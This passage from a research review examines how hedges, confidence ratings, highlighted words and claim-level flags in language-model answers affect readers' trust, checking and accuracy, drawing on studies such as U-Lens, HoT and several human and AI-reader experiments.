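No published experiment seems to have varied the hedges from claim to claim in a model's ordinary prose and then asked people how much they believed each claim, or which hedges they remembered. Band and colleagues came closest. Their human readers made well-calibrated forecasts from paragraphs that expressed varying degrees of confidence, but those forecasts don't show whether a hedge on one claim also changed what readers thought of the claims next to it.

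### Hedges and other cues in ordinary text

Peters and colleagues compared how laypeople, scientists and models read general claims about science. They tested three wordings of scientific conclusions: a plain general claim, a past-tense version, and a hedged version with phrases such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants thought that the past-tense and hedged versions applied less widely than the plain claim. They also found the hedged version less credible than the plain claim, and the past-tense version slightly more credible.

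Readers may therefore take "marovine shortened colds" to apply only to the people in the trial, without doubting the result, while "marovine might shorten colds" probably leads them both to limit the finding and to doubt it. A writer could use the past tense for a sound but narrow finding and a hedge for a doubtful one. This would work only if readers noticed the difference between two neighbouring sentences, which the study didn't test.

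A writer can also put the caution in a separate sentence. *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing* describes Hyland's distinction between hedging with single words, such as "could", and with whole sentences about the limits of the research. "There are no results in people" is probably harder to overlook than "may", but the reader has to connect it to the right claim.

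Readers also see signs of uncertainty in features that weren't meant to signal it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to read long answers and highlight anything that seemed uncertain. Exact dates, numbers and names often made them suspicious, as did vague wording and dense detail. One participant asked why an answer gave 1968 as the year of a first detection when it had already mentioned an observation in 1054. Both dates could be right, because astronomers saw a supernova in 1054 and found the pulsar it left behind in 1968.

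*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. So people can use differences within one answer, at least when two statements contradict each other, though a single "may" is much easier to miss than a contradiction.

### Tests with AI models as readers

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used three AI models in place of human readers. The models read an answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. The paper sorts the answers into four groups, based on whether the answer was right and whether a model had judged it correctly without the explanation. The score is the average accuracy across the four groups, weighted equally, and random guessing would score 0.5.

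They first rewrote the least confident answers to sound uncertain, varying the share they rewrote from none to all. If well-placed hedges help readers, the best share should be in between. In most cases it was either none or all, and the improvement was usually below 0.02. Hedging every answer therefore worked about as well as hedging only the doubtful ones.

Flags on individual claims helped more. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in an explanation, and the rewritten text included a note beside any claim with a problem. This raised the score by between 0.026 and 0.086, with the largest gain, from 0.625 to 0.711, on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to academic questions. The flags also added knowledge that the original model lacked, so this doesn't show that marking single claims works better than hedging whole answers. No people read the flagged answers. The only comparison with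 human readers covered 40 mathematics problems, on which 19 students and the AI judges agreed moderately well.

Zyskind also used AI readers to test how they interpret vague answers about whether a research question was new. When an answer didn't plainly say that the question was open, 84% of the readers' recommendations were to pursue the project but explain what it added to earlier work, compared with 23% when the answer was plain. Even after a vague answer, the readers usually thought it unlikely that anyone had studied the question, and they almost never recommended dropping the project. A human researcher who skims a vague answer might be more likely to miss that the question was open.

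### Marking words, reasoning steps or the whole answer

Experiments with people have mostly used visual marks instead of hedges. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw red shading on uncertain words, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or a single bar for the whole answer. Before choosing yes or no, participants could open links in the answer or search the web.

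| What the display marked | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Words | 73.0% | No significant drop | No significant drop | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant drop | No significant drop | 61.7% |

No display improved people's accuracy. Compared with no marks, shading words raised agreement with the AI from 82.7% to 88.6% when it was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. These changes cancelled out because half the answers were wrong. With a model that is usually right, the same increase would raise accuracy a little, but only because people would agree with the model more often, without getting better at telling which answers to trust.

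The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but people who saw it checked other sources less and were less confident in their own answers (3.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.25 without any marks). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the percentages as a substitute for checking. It's unclear how much link clicking fell, because the paper gives an overall rate of 31.8% with the diagram but elsewhere reports 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average 31.8%.

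The level of detail may not have caused these effects, because the displays differed in other ways. The shading came from token probabilities, and readers could adjust a threshold to hide the weaker marks. The percentages in the diagram and the bar came from the model's own statements. The diagram also set out arguments for and against the answer. People may have checked less because it seemed to contain everything they needed, which is the reason one participant gave for not checking.

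Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design on the grounds that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own estimation method and display. The results can therefore help someone choose between these three displays, but not decide whether to hedge a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph.

The 5.6-point rise in agreement is also uncertain, because the study tested about a dozen outcomes and some could reach significance by chance. Token probabilities reflect the choice of wording as well as doubt about facts, so the shading could draw attention to harmless words. Some participants used the shading to decide where to look, while others called it "visual noise".

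### One confidence rating for the whole answer

The single bar made little difference, and a much larger study of whole-answer ratings also found small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers had a high or low confidence rating, shown as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage. Others had icons for sources, alone or with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. The rest had no indicator.

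On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small difference given that the percentages were 85% and 30%. The difference didn't depend significantly on the type of indicator, so a sentence such as "not all the sources I checked agree" had about as much effect as a number. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so participants could barely tell them apart by themselves.

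Interviews with eight AI users suggest one reason confidence ratings have so little effect. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between these meanings during the interview. If "85%" means 85% of the answer is accurate, the reader still doesn't know which parts to doubt. One interviewee assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again.

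In a survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways respondents checked its answers. They more often looked for information online or reviewed the sources. One interviewee suggested putting the doubtful parts of an answer in bold and asking readers to fact-check them.

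### Highlighting parts of an answer

Earlier studies had tested similar ideas, with mixed results. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested six ways of showing how factual an answer was. People trusted the model more with each of the six than with no scores. Trust rose among people who had at first rated the answer's accuracy low and fell among those who had rated it high, especially when the scores marked individual phrases.

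This looks like better-adjusted trust, but some of it may occur because people who give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a lower one the next time, whatever they see in between. The average increase also suggests that some people took the scores as a sign of a better system, whether or not they also took them as a warning about particular phrases.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested highlighting uncertain words and cites earlier work in which such highlights reduced over-reliance during information searches. It warns that readers need to know that the highlights show uncertainty about words, not about meaning. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

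Marks that seem to show support can make readers worse at catching wrong answers. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, highlighted the facts in an answer that came from the question, so that readers could trace them. They asked 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with a limit of two minutes each. Students who saw highlights were faster than those who didn't (47 seconds on average, compared with 62) and accepted more of the right answers (84.5%, compared with 78.8%), but they caught fewer of the wrong ones (54.8%, compared with 72.2%).

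The highlights raised readers' accuracy by 5.7 points when the model's answer was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when the answer was wrong, so they help overall only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues argue that models usually are right that often. But people check answers mainly to find errors, and the highlights made errors harder to find.

### Helping readers choose what to check

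Readers of a long answer rarely have time to check every claim. Mei and colleagues designed a system called U-Lens to help them choose which ones to check. It marks doubtful words, sentences and longer passages, as well as statements that may conflict with each other. A panel lists these in order of priority, and each has a card that describes the possible error, such as confusing two locations, and suggests how to check it.

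U-Lens ranks the items using a classifier that estimates how likely each one is to be supported, based on signals such as token probabilities. Mei and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on 7,059 items, taken from 150 answers and labelled by a model with web search. For possible conflicts between statements, U-Lens uses another model's confidence that a conflict exists.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 took part in a test of U-Lens. Each reviewed two long answers by Qwen3 8B before passing them on to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens with one answer, and with the other they saw only a label of low, medium or high support for each sentence. Both displays used the same classifier. Participants had to make exactly five checks per answer, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

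| Result | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note for the teammate, out of 5 | 3.59 | 2.75 |

The difference in correct judgements could be due to chance, but the other three were significant. Participants also found U-Lens less demanding, and 13 of the 18 said it helped them notice details they would otherwise have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace.

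The results suggest readers can use information about separate claims when a system marks where to look and describes what the problem might be. But the test had no group that read plain text, so it can't show whether the simpler sentence labels helped at all. It also can't separate the effects of smaller marks, ranking and explanations.

Almost every passage that participants checked with U-Lens contained an error, yet more than a quarter of their judgements were wrong. They had found the right passages to check but couldn't always establish what was true. The same difficulty may explain why better information about uncertainty didn't lead to better answers in the medical experiment, where many participants did consult other sources.

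### When unmarked text looks checked

Zhang and colleagues, who trained a probe to find uncertain claims in long answers, warn that if an answer highlights some claims as doubtful, readers could reasonably assume that someone has checked the rest. The risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats every time.

Human checkers found that 372 of 2,000 claims were false. If an interface marked only the 20% of claims that the probe rated most uncertain, a reader who checked only the marked claims would miss 168 of the false ones (45%).

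About half of the marked claims would be false, but only about one in ten of the unmarked claims would be. A reader who knew the overall error rate should therefore still trust an unmarked claim somewhat more than before, but should not treat it as verified.

Research on misinformation provides some evidence that people make this mistake. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an "implied truth effect", in which warning labels on some posts make people trust unlabelled posts more because they assume those posts have passed a fact check. But it also cites work in which warnings made people more suspicious of authentic information. Marking some claims as uncertain could therefore raise or lower trust in the unmarked ones. Posts usually come from different people, while a chatbot's answer has one source, so a doubtful claim may make readers distrust the whole answer.

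In ordinary prose, an unhedged claim may seem well supported even if the answer contains no marks of confidence. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* found little difference in believability between plain statements about an event and statements in which the speaker claimed to have seen it, possibly because people assume a speaker has first-hand evidence unless told otherwise. They may assume something similar about chatbots.

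The interviews about U-Lens show how marks can change what people read. One participant didn't read the unmarked text very carefully. Another said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked, even if it contained an error. But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages. Mei and colleagues measured how well people chose and judged their five checks, but they don't report how many errors people missed in the unmarked text.

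No published experiment seems to have tested this risk directly in long answers from a model, by comparing how much people believe the same unmarked claim with and without marks on the claims around it. The closest evidence comes from the puzzle task of Poelitz and colleagues, where hedging some replies had mixed effects on how often people accepted unhedged errors in other replies.
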